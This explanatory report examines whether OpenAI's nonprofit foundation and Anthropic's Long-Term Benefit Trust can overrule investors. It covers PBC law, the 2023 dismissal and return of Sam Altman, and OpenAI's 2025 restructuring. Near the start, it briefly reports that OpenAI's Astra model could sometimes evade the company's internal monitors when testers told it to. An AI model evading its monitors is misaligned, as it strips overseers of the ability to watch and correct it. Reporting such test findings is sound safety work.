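# Nonprofit control and benefit trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic: can they overrule investors?

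## What problem are nonprofit control and benefit trusts meant to solve?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are for-profit companies that have given control of their boards to bodies other than ordinary investors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and can also remove them. At Anthropic, a majority of directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders of both companies expected AI to become dangerous enough that companies should not base every decision about it on profit. Whether these arrangements serve that purpose depends on the power of the foundation and the trust to override investors, that is, to make a decision against investors' financial interest and have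 the company carry it out.

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026 shows the kind of question at issue. On September 1, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model broadly on September 3. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

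OpenAI may well have judged correctly, but the standard it applied leaves a great deal to the judgment of the people applying it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for such cases, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No formula determines from test results whether safeguards are sufficient, so somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The people who decide work for a company whose investors and shareholding staff gain when a model ships.

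Anthropic has faced a similar choice. In April 2026 it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. By then its run-rate revenue, an annual figure estimated from a recent short period, had passed $47 billion, or roughly $4 billion a month, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Holding back one model puts only part of that revenue at risk, but even a small part is a lot of money to give up for a danger that may never materialise.

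### The ordinary chain of control

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who appoint and oversee the chief executive, who in turn manages the staff. When Anthropic described its new Trust in 2023, it listed three ways this arrangement ties directors to stockholders' financial interests. Stockholders can elect and remove directors, they can sue directors who neglect their duties, and companies often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when stockholders do. Only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue. A director who holds back a lucrative AI model for the public's sake may therefore anger people who can replace her, and the public has no comparable way to reward her.

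Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, at least to a degree, for prices and terms that reflect what the deal costs them. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using a company's AI model can't do this, because it has no contract with that company. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities. Anthropic argued that the larger they are, the worse the ordinary chain of control serves the people who bear them, and it expected the externalities of AI to be unprecedentedly large.

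Pressure for profit can also come from outside the company. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes as its starting point. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a scrupulous company and raise its profits by abandoning its scruples. Small stockholders know that their own shares will not decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who anticipate such a bid abandon the scruples themselves to keep control.

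The chapter then argues that AI companies have more to fear from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have large stakes in a company's future profits and need no vote to influence it. AI companies depend on a small pool of researchers, whom they pay partly in shares, and on technology giants such as Microsoft, which has been both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Researchers can resign and suppliers can withdraw. Changing only who elects a company's directors therefore leaves in place the pressure for profit that comes from its employees and suppliers.

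### The legal parts

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty when managing something on behalf of others. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the directors of a conventional corporation owe that loyalty to the stockholders. They may consider other groups' interests only as far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In practice, directors have more freedom than this rule suggests, because courts do not second-guess business decisions they make with care and without a conflict of interest. A director can also often argue that a safety measure protects the company's value in the long run.

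A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to the organisation's charitable purposes. Because there are no stockholders to sue the directors, those duties are typically enforced by fellow directors and by the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity". A nonprofit may control a for-profit company, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

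A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs. The balancing duty is a weak constraint because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The law also treats directors as having met their duties to stockholders and the company if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

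Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in a case unrelated to AI (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A private PBC that needed money raised it from two existing investors, on terms that would lift their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, complaining mainly that the directors who negotiated the deal had not properly tested the market for a better one. Directors who sell control of a conventional corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that this cannot be the sole aim of a PBC's directors, and it dismissed the claims. A PBC's board can therefore put safety ahead of price with little fear of losing in court. By the same reasoning, a board that has studied a model's risks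 and has no conflict of interest can release the model with little fear of losing.

Purpose trusts are rarer. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has a stated purpose and no beneficiaries, so whoever sets it up must name someone else to enforce its terms. It can hold shares in a company, including shares with voting rights.

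The number of votes a share carries depends on its class, and a company can create classes that separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to list its shares, describes two extreme examples. The Trust's Class T stock elects a majority of the directors and has no economic rights. Class N stock, which belongs mainly to strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as the shares on sale to the public but no vote except where the law requires one.

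### Permission, disinterest and appointment

A company that wants to let its directors put public safety ahead of profit can change what the law lets them consider, what they personally stand to gain, or who chooses them. People discussing AI companies often treat these as a single change, but a company can make any one of them without the others.

PBC status allows directors to weigh the public benefit against profit, but if investors still elect the board, they can replace directors who do so. Directors can also have a financial stake in these decisions, because under the Delaware statute owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest when they balance the two. A company can go further and require directors to put the public benefit first. In 2025, OpenAI agreed that OpenAI Group's directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The effect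 of such a requirement still depends on the people who can enforce it.

Taking away decision-makers' financial stake removes one reason to favour a risky release, but it doesn't give them a reason to oppose one. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call people in such positions "self-appointed mission guardians". They summarise the usual criticism, which is that these guardians have no incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who hold shares. Owning no stock also doesn't protect a director from being replaced if investors choose who fills her seat.

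Moving the power to appoint directors away from investors addresses that last problem, because investors then no longer decide whether a director keeps her seat. Much depends on who holds that power instead. The change also doesn't automatically affect pay, so executives, researchers and even the directors appointed by the new body may still hold shares.

Anthropic was already a PBC when it created its Trust, and in 2023 it explained why it thought that status was insufficient. PBC law gave its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest when deciding whether to deploy a system, for example, but did not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders or align their incentives with the public's. The Trust was meant to do both by having trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic called the result "a different kind of stockholder".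 It had extreme cases in mind, such as making sure that leaders test future models for catastrophic risks when they would otherwise race to be first to market. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public benefit.

Academic opinion supports Anthropic on this point, which matters because a company announcing a new structure has reason to stress the faults of the old one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports scholars' doubts that PBC law can hold directors to account if they choose to betray the public interest. Only stockholders with sizeable holdings can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit. Some scholars think the PBC form is nearly redundant, since courts already defer to the directors of ordinary corporations.

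### What an override requires

Even for a body that appoints the whole board, choosing directors is a slow and indirect way to stop a company from releasing a particular dangerous model on its launch date. Five things have to go right for a controlling body to override investors.

1. It must know of the danger. Anthropic's trustees can ask the company for information, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidences, according to the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.
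2. It must be willing to act. Trustees who gain nothing from stopping a release, and who hear every day from people who would lose by it, may simply let it go ahead.
3. It must have the legal power. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under the commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained.
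4. Others must obey it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed itself.
5. It must survive the reaction. The independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that they would end sales by its Israeli licensee, and in 2022 the parent company, Unilever, gave the licensee the right to sell there permanently.

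The rest of this report applies these five tests to both companies. A body has to pass all of them, so the OpenAI board of 2023 failed despite its ample legal power, because it was not obeyed. The tests also affect each other. Fried and Reiter note that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can terminate the Trust and remove the directors it appointed, and they expect this to deter the trustees from drastic action. If they are right, the trustees' doubts about surviving the reaction will look to outsiders like unwillingness to act.

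That makes the record hard to interpret. A controlling body that never overrides anyone may be weak, or its power may be so clear that executives drop risky plans before it has to act. The five tests measure only whether a controlling body can prevail over investors, so one that passes them all can still prevail when it is mistaken. Fried and Reiter argue that such bodies can do too much as well as too little, and that OpenAI's board in 2023 may have left the company less safe than before, because several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

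## Why did the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 not last?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, using one of the strongest legal powers a controlling body can have. Investors had no vote, and the board's opponents had almost no legal means of resisting. But by the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

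### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so it depended on donations. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says that only about $130 million arrived, according to the magazine article *Non-profit motives*.

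In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors and offer staff something like shares. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and hiring, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It called the new company a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

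OpenAI capped the first round of investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples. *Non-profit motives* reported that OpenAI also changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that increase compounds, the cap doubles in about four years.

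The cap on investors' returns determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but it did very little to reduce the pressure for profit before then. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold is still far from a hundredfold cap, and loses as much from a delayed product as any other stockholder would. The nonprofit's board was responsible for protecting the mission from that pressure.

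On paper, the board had the power it needed to make Altman's removal last. It controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

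Microsoft accepted these terms too. It had invested $13 billion by November 2023, more than anyone else, but had no seat on the board. Its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's six directors would decide when OpenAI had reached that point, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'*. In principle, the directors could therefore deny Microsoft the most valuable technology OpenAI might ever make. That power may have been narrower than it looked. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) suggests that the two companies agreed to define AGI in their contract as a product generating $100 billion in profits. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI, because it supplied the company's cloud computing and could afford to hire all of OpenAI's employees.

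### Four votes out of six

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman; its president and board chair, Greg Brockman; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Several directors left in quick succession before the removal, which gave Sutskever and the three outsiders a majority.

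Fortune (2023) reported that none of the six board members held a financial stake in the company. That seems to be wrong about Sutskever. OpenAI made the claim only for its independent directors, and Sutskever testified that he owned equity when he resigned in May 2024. At the trial in May 2026, he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). So of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Sutskever had money at stake.

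Toner gave the fullest public account of the directors' reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while describing himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures on several occasions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example from late 2022, when Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

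In October 2023, two senior executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots as evidence. Around the same time, according to Toner, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board because she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper had been close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

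The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". At the trial, Altman disputed the accusations, attributed the affair partly to "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News reported.

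### From Friday to Wednesday

The four directors voted on Thursday, November 16, to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call at about noon on Friday and announced the decision half an hour later. In OpenAI's published statement (2023), they gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

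By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a deal that would let employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal in doubt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had known nothing about the board's plans. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff.

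Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed with Anthropic a merger in which its leaders would take over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In another meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he did not think this was such a case.

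On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Nadella led the talks between executives, investors and directors, according to Fortune (2023). Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was trying to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

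Late that night, Pacific time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he was threatening to quit. Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" at OpenAI because it did not intend to be surprised again.

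The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday, November 21, and OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return as chief executive. Neither he nor Brockman got back a seat on the board, and Altman agreed to an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. The following week, OpenAI confirmed the new board and said Microsoft would have a nonvoting observer on it. Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers.

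### The review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI never published their report, so outsiders know about it mainly from a summary OpenAI released in March 2024.

The summary offers some support to both sides. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement. Taylor told reporters that the directors had also acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

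WilmerHale found that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a director can be angry about false information on safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The finding does mean that the 2023 dispute was about oversight and that nobody was trying to stop the release of a model.

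The board endorsed Altman's return, gave him back his board seat, and elected three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* that lawyers at the 2026 trial showed the jury text messages in which Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had discussed possible new directors for the board that oversees Altman. The messages do not prove that Microsoft chose any of them.

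### Money, and staff who could leave

One explanation for the board's defeat is that no legal structure could have withstood the pressure on it. OpenAI's investors could not remove a director, but they could help employees leave. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and perhaps very valuable shares, and has to trust that colleagues will follow. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed much of that risk. By one count, 745 employees signed the letter threatening to resign. If all of them had left, the board would have controlled a company of about 25 people.

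Microsoft could also bear the loss of OpenAI better than the board could. Nadella testified that if the company had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. Besides weakening the directors' bargaining position, this meant that they could not have stopped the research by letting OpenAI collapse, even if Toner was right that destroying the company could serve its mission. Most of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to humanity.

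At least one employee signed the letter for this reason. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, according to a trial report that SarkariForms republished. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Her testimony makes it hard to explain the letter by money alone. Toner said that some employees were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their teams or feared for their jobs. She also said that many were afraid of what Altman would do to his critics if he won, and once most of the company had signed, a missing name would have been easy to notice. Taylor responded that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, which is about right but doesn't show why they did.

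Sutskever had more money at stake than almost anyone, but he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity. At the trial, he said he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", CTech reported. He may misjudge his own motives, but the threat he described was real enough to persuade someone who did not care about the money.

The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen link the crisis to OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company, which they think led to friction on the board. The pairing brought together directors with no financial stake in the company and hundreds of employees with a large one. But boards often dismiss chief executives, and their staff rarely threaten to leave together. If Altman had been unpopular, the same board under the same structure might have replaced him without much trouble. Financial pressure and the staff's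 ability to leave for other jobs explain why the directors could not win once nearly everyone had turned against them, but they don't explain as well why nearly everyone did.

### A badly prepared dismissal

Sutskever said the board had rushed the process because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's departure. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors did not foresee that removing Altman would destabilise the company.

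The directors had prepared little before removing Altman. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against him, and they had chosen her to replace him, yet within two days she was working to bring him back. In testimony that lawyers played at the trial, she still said that he had told people opposite things and had been "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors seem to have assumed that an executive who complained about Altman would also want him gone. They had no successor ready who would stand by their decision, and no plan in case Murati didn't.

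The directors also failed to explain themselves. Employees deciding on Monday whether to sign the letter faced the likely collapse of the company and the loss of a large payout, and the board had given them only one sentence about candour to justify the removal. Nadella could not get specifics from the directors either. He testified that he suspected "jealousies" and thought the whole affair "amateur city", though he had his own reasons to belittle a board that had not kept him informed.

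Toner has a serious answer to part of this criticism. She said it was clear to all four directors that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine them if he got any hint of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever had the same fear, and what happened after the announcement suggests that they were right about Altman's ability to rally support. A full inquiry in which he could answer the charges would have been fairer, but it would have given him weeks to organise the resistance that he organised in a weekend. If a controlling body has to consult investors and executives before it dismisses a chief executive, it may be unable to dismiss him.

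That argument justifies the directors' secrecy only until the vote, because they no longer needed surprise afterwards. They may have stayed silent to shield the executives who had confided in them, but they could have given the examples that Toner gave six months later, such as the launch of ChatGPT or the ownership of the fund, without exposing anyone.

The record gives little reason to think that a good explanation or better preparation would have kept Altman out. Murati knew the evidence better than any other employee, and she still wanted him back. Microsoft's offer and the share sale would have been just as attractive to staff who had read the memo. Better preparation might still have won the directors some time and a more favourable settlement.

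### Was the board wrong?

Altman's supporters explain it more simply, saying that the directors made a bad decision and the company corrected it. The best evidence for this comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about his memo. In it, Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the safety committee. He admitted that he had not known whether the model went through the committee or whether Altman had opposed that. He had heard the story from Murati and had not checked it with the company lawyer it concerned. He had also repeated her claims that earlier employers had pushed out both Altman and Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said several times that it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

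This is poor work for a document meant to end someone's career, and it supports WilmerHale's complaint about the missing inquiry, but it doesn't show that the accusations were false. Sutskever said he had learned nothing since to change his mind about the GPT-4 Turbo episode. In sworn testimony, Toner, McCauley and Murati all described Altman as untruthful, and at least some of what Toner described had happened to her directly. WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also compatible with the view that it permitted removal, since directors don't need proof of wrongdoing to replace a chief executive. Toner argued that a part-time board can't oversee a company if it can't believe its main source of information, whatever the explanation for each incident.

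The review cannot settle the matter. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and they may well have judged the evidence fairly, but too little of the review is public for outsiders to check.

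More importantly, Altman returned before the review took place. The employees who signed the letter had not read Sutskever's memo, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman without knowing what he had done, so neither could judge whether the board was right. If the board was wrong, they corrected its mistake by luck, because the same letter and offer would have defeated a board with excellent evidence. Whether the board was right therefore explains very little of the outcome, though it matters a good deal for whether to regret it.

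A combination of the other two accounts best fits the record. The directors' secrecy and silence helped turn the staff against them, and Microsoft's readiness to hire those employees made the loss of support decisive. It is hard to say from a single case how much each contributed, though Murati's switching sides suggests that preparation mattered less than the directors' critics tend to think.

### Which conditions failed

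The directors were willing to remove Altman, the company's founder, and had the legal power to do so. They dismissed him when OpenAI was worth tens of billions of dollars and its employees were about to sell shares, and at least one director was prepared to see the company destroyed. The 2019 rules worked as OpenAI had promised its first investors they would. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but it had no vote and did not get even a phone call in advance.

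The board had learned enough to stop trusting Altman, but much of its information came late and through one executive, and it could not be sure which of her accounts would hold up. Any controlling body that depends on a chief executive for information faces this problem, because his dishonesty gives it more reason to remove him but also makes its case harder to prove.

The removal did not last because OpenAI's leadership and staff would not obey the board. The first interim chief executive worked against the decision, other executives told the board to back down, and nearly all employees threatened to leave. Altman did not have to challenge his dismissal in court, because he and his allies could make it impossible for the directors to run the company without him.

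The reaction also led to Sutskever, Toner and McCauley losing their board seats within days, and Altman regained his in less than four months. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, including the right to dismiss him again. But two of the three directors on the board immediately after his return had joined as part of the deal to bring him back, and the third, D'Angelo, had seen the reaction to the first dismissal.

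## What did the attorneys general secure when OpenAI was restructured in 2025?

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. OpenAI had planned to end that control but changed course while the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, were reviewing its plans. Both officials obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the final version. The commitments give the Foundation a clear power to stop the release of a model on safety grounds. On most other matters, the Foundation has less power than the nonprofit had in 2023.

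### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreement

Under the plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024, the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority stockholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose supporters include lawyers and former OpenAI employees. In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit's planned stake was worth about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation and 9% of the valuation it was then seeking from investors.

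Not For Private Gain sent *An Open Letter* to both attorneys general in April 2025. The letter relies on the wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is at most a means to that. The campaign argued that nonprofit control was so important to this purpose that giving it up would breach a duty to the public. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, also campaigned. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California could act against OpenAI, although the nonprofit was incorporated in another state, because it had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there.

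OpenAI reversed course on nonprofit control on May 5, 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after "serious deliberation", talks with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more directly credits "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. In February, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Voting rights that let a nonprofit protect its mission also protect directors from stockholders who want to replace them for other reasons.

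In a second letter on May 12, the Not For Private Gain campaign argued that nonprofit control alone would not make the mission enforceable. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing company put the mission above everything else, but the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance it against profit, unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, gives them a stricter duty. The attorneys general later partly addressed this problem.

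Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. She wanted the safety mission to take priority over investors' financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the nonprofit to get a fair deal, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit was giving up its right to all profits above the investors' caps in exchange for shares, and it was hard to judge whether the shares were worth as much. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps.

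Bonta told Fortune that his office had spent a year and a half on "a robust investigation" of the original plan and its replacement. His agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated October 27, and Jennings announced her decision a day later. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta promised not to object as long as OpenAI had left out no important facts, but neither formally approved the deal. Bonta relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations and reserved all his rights.

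### Who can appoint and remove directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board also has "the power and authority" to remove them, but here the memorandum leaves out the word "sole".

The omission matters because OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain found this rule in the certificate, along with a limit that prevents stockholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. OpenAI's public description of the arrangement, *Our structure*, mentions only that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time".

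Investors would find this power hard to use. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation, which held 26% of the company when the deal closed, opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes must be in favour to reach two-thirds. Microsoft held 27%, so the other investors, with 47%, could not have removed a director whom both the Foundation and Microsoft supported. Even with enough votes, investors could remove at most two members of a seven-person board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

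So investors can't take over the board this way, but they could punish individual directors. A director who expects to vote on an unpopular safety measure may take that into account. The threat will grow if OpenAI keeps issuing shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, for example, investors would need fewer than eight in ten of the remaining votes.

The Foundation could also give up its control. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock, "if ever". OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares. The memorandum does not explicitly list surrendering the shares as an event that requires notice, but a surrender would very likely count as a change of control.

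A stock market listing is the most obvious occasion for such a change, since new investors may want a say over directors. On the day the deal closed, Altman called a listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing, and found no amendments to the charter as of September 2026.

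As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to do any of the following:

- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
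- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock

Without these consent rights, the company could make the Foundation's power to appoint directors worthless without removing it, for instance by selling the business to a company the Foundation did not control. But the rights protect little beyond the governance structure, and the Foundation has no veto over a budget, a data-centre contract or the choice of a chief executive.

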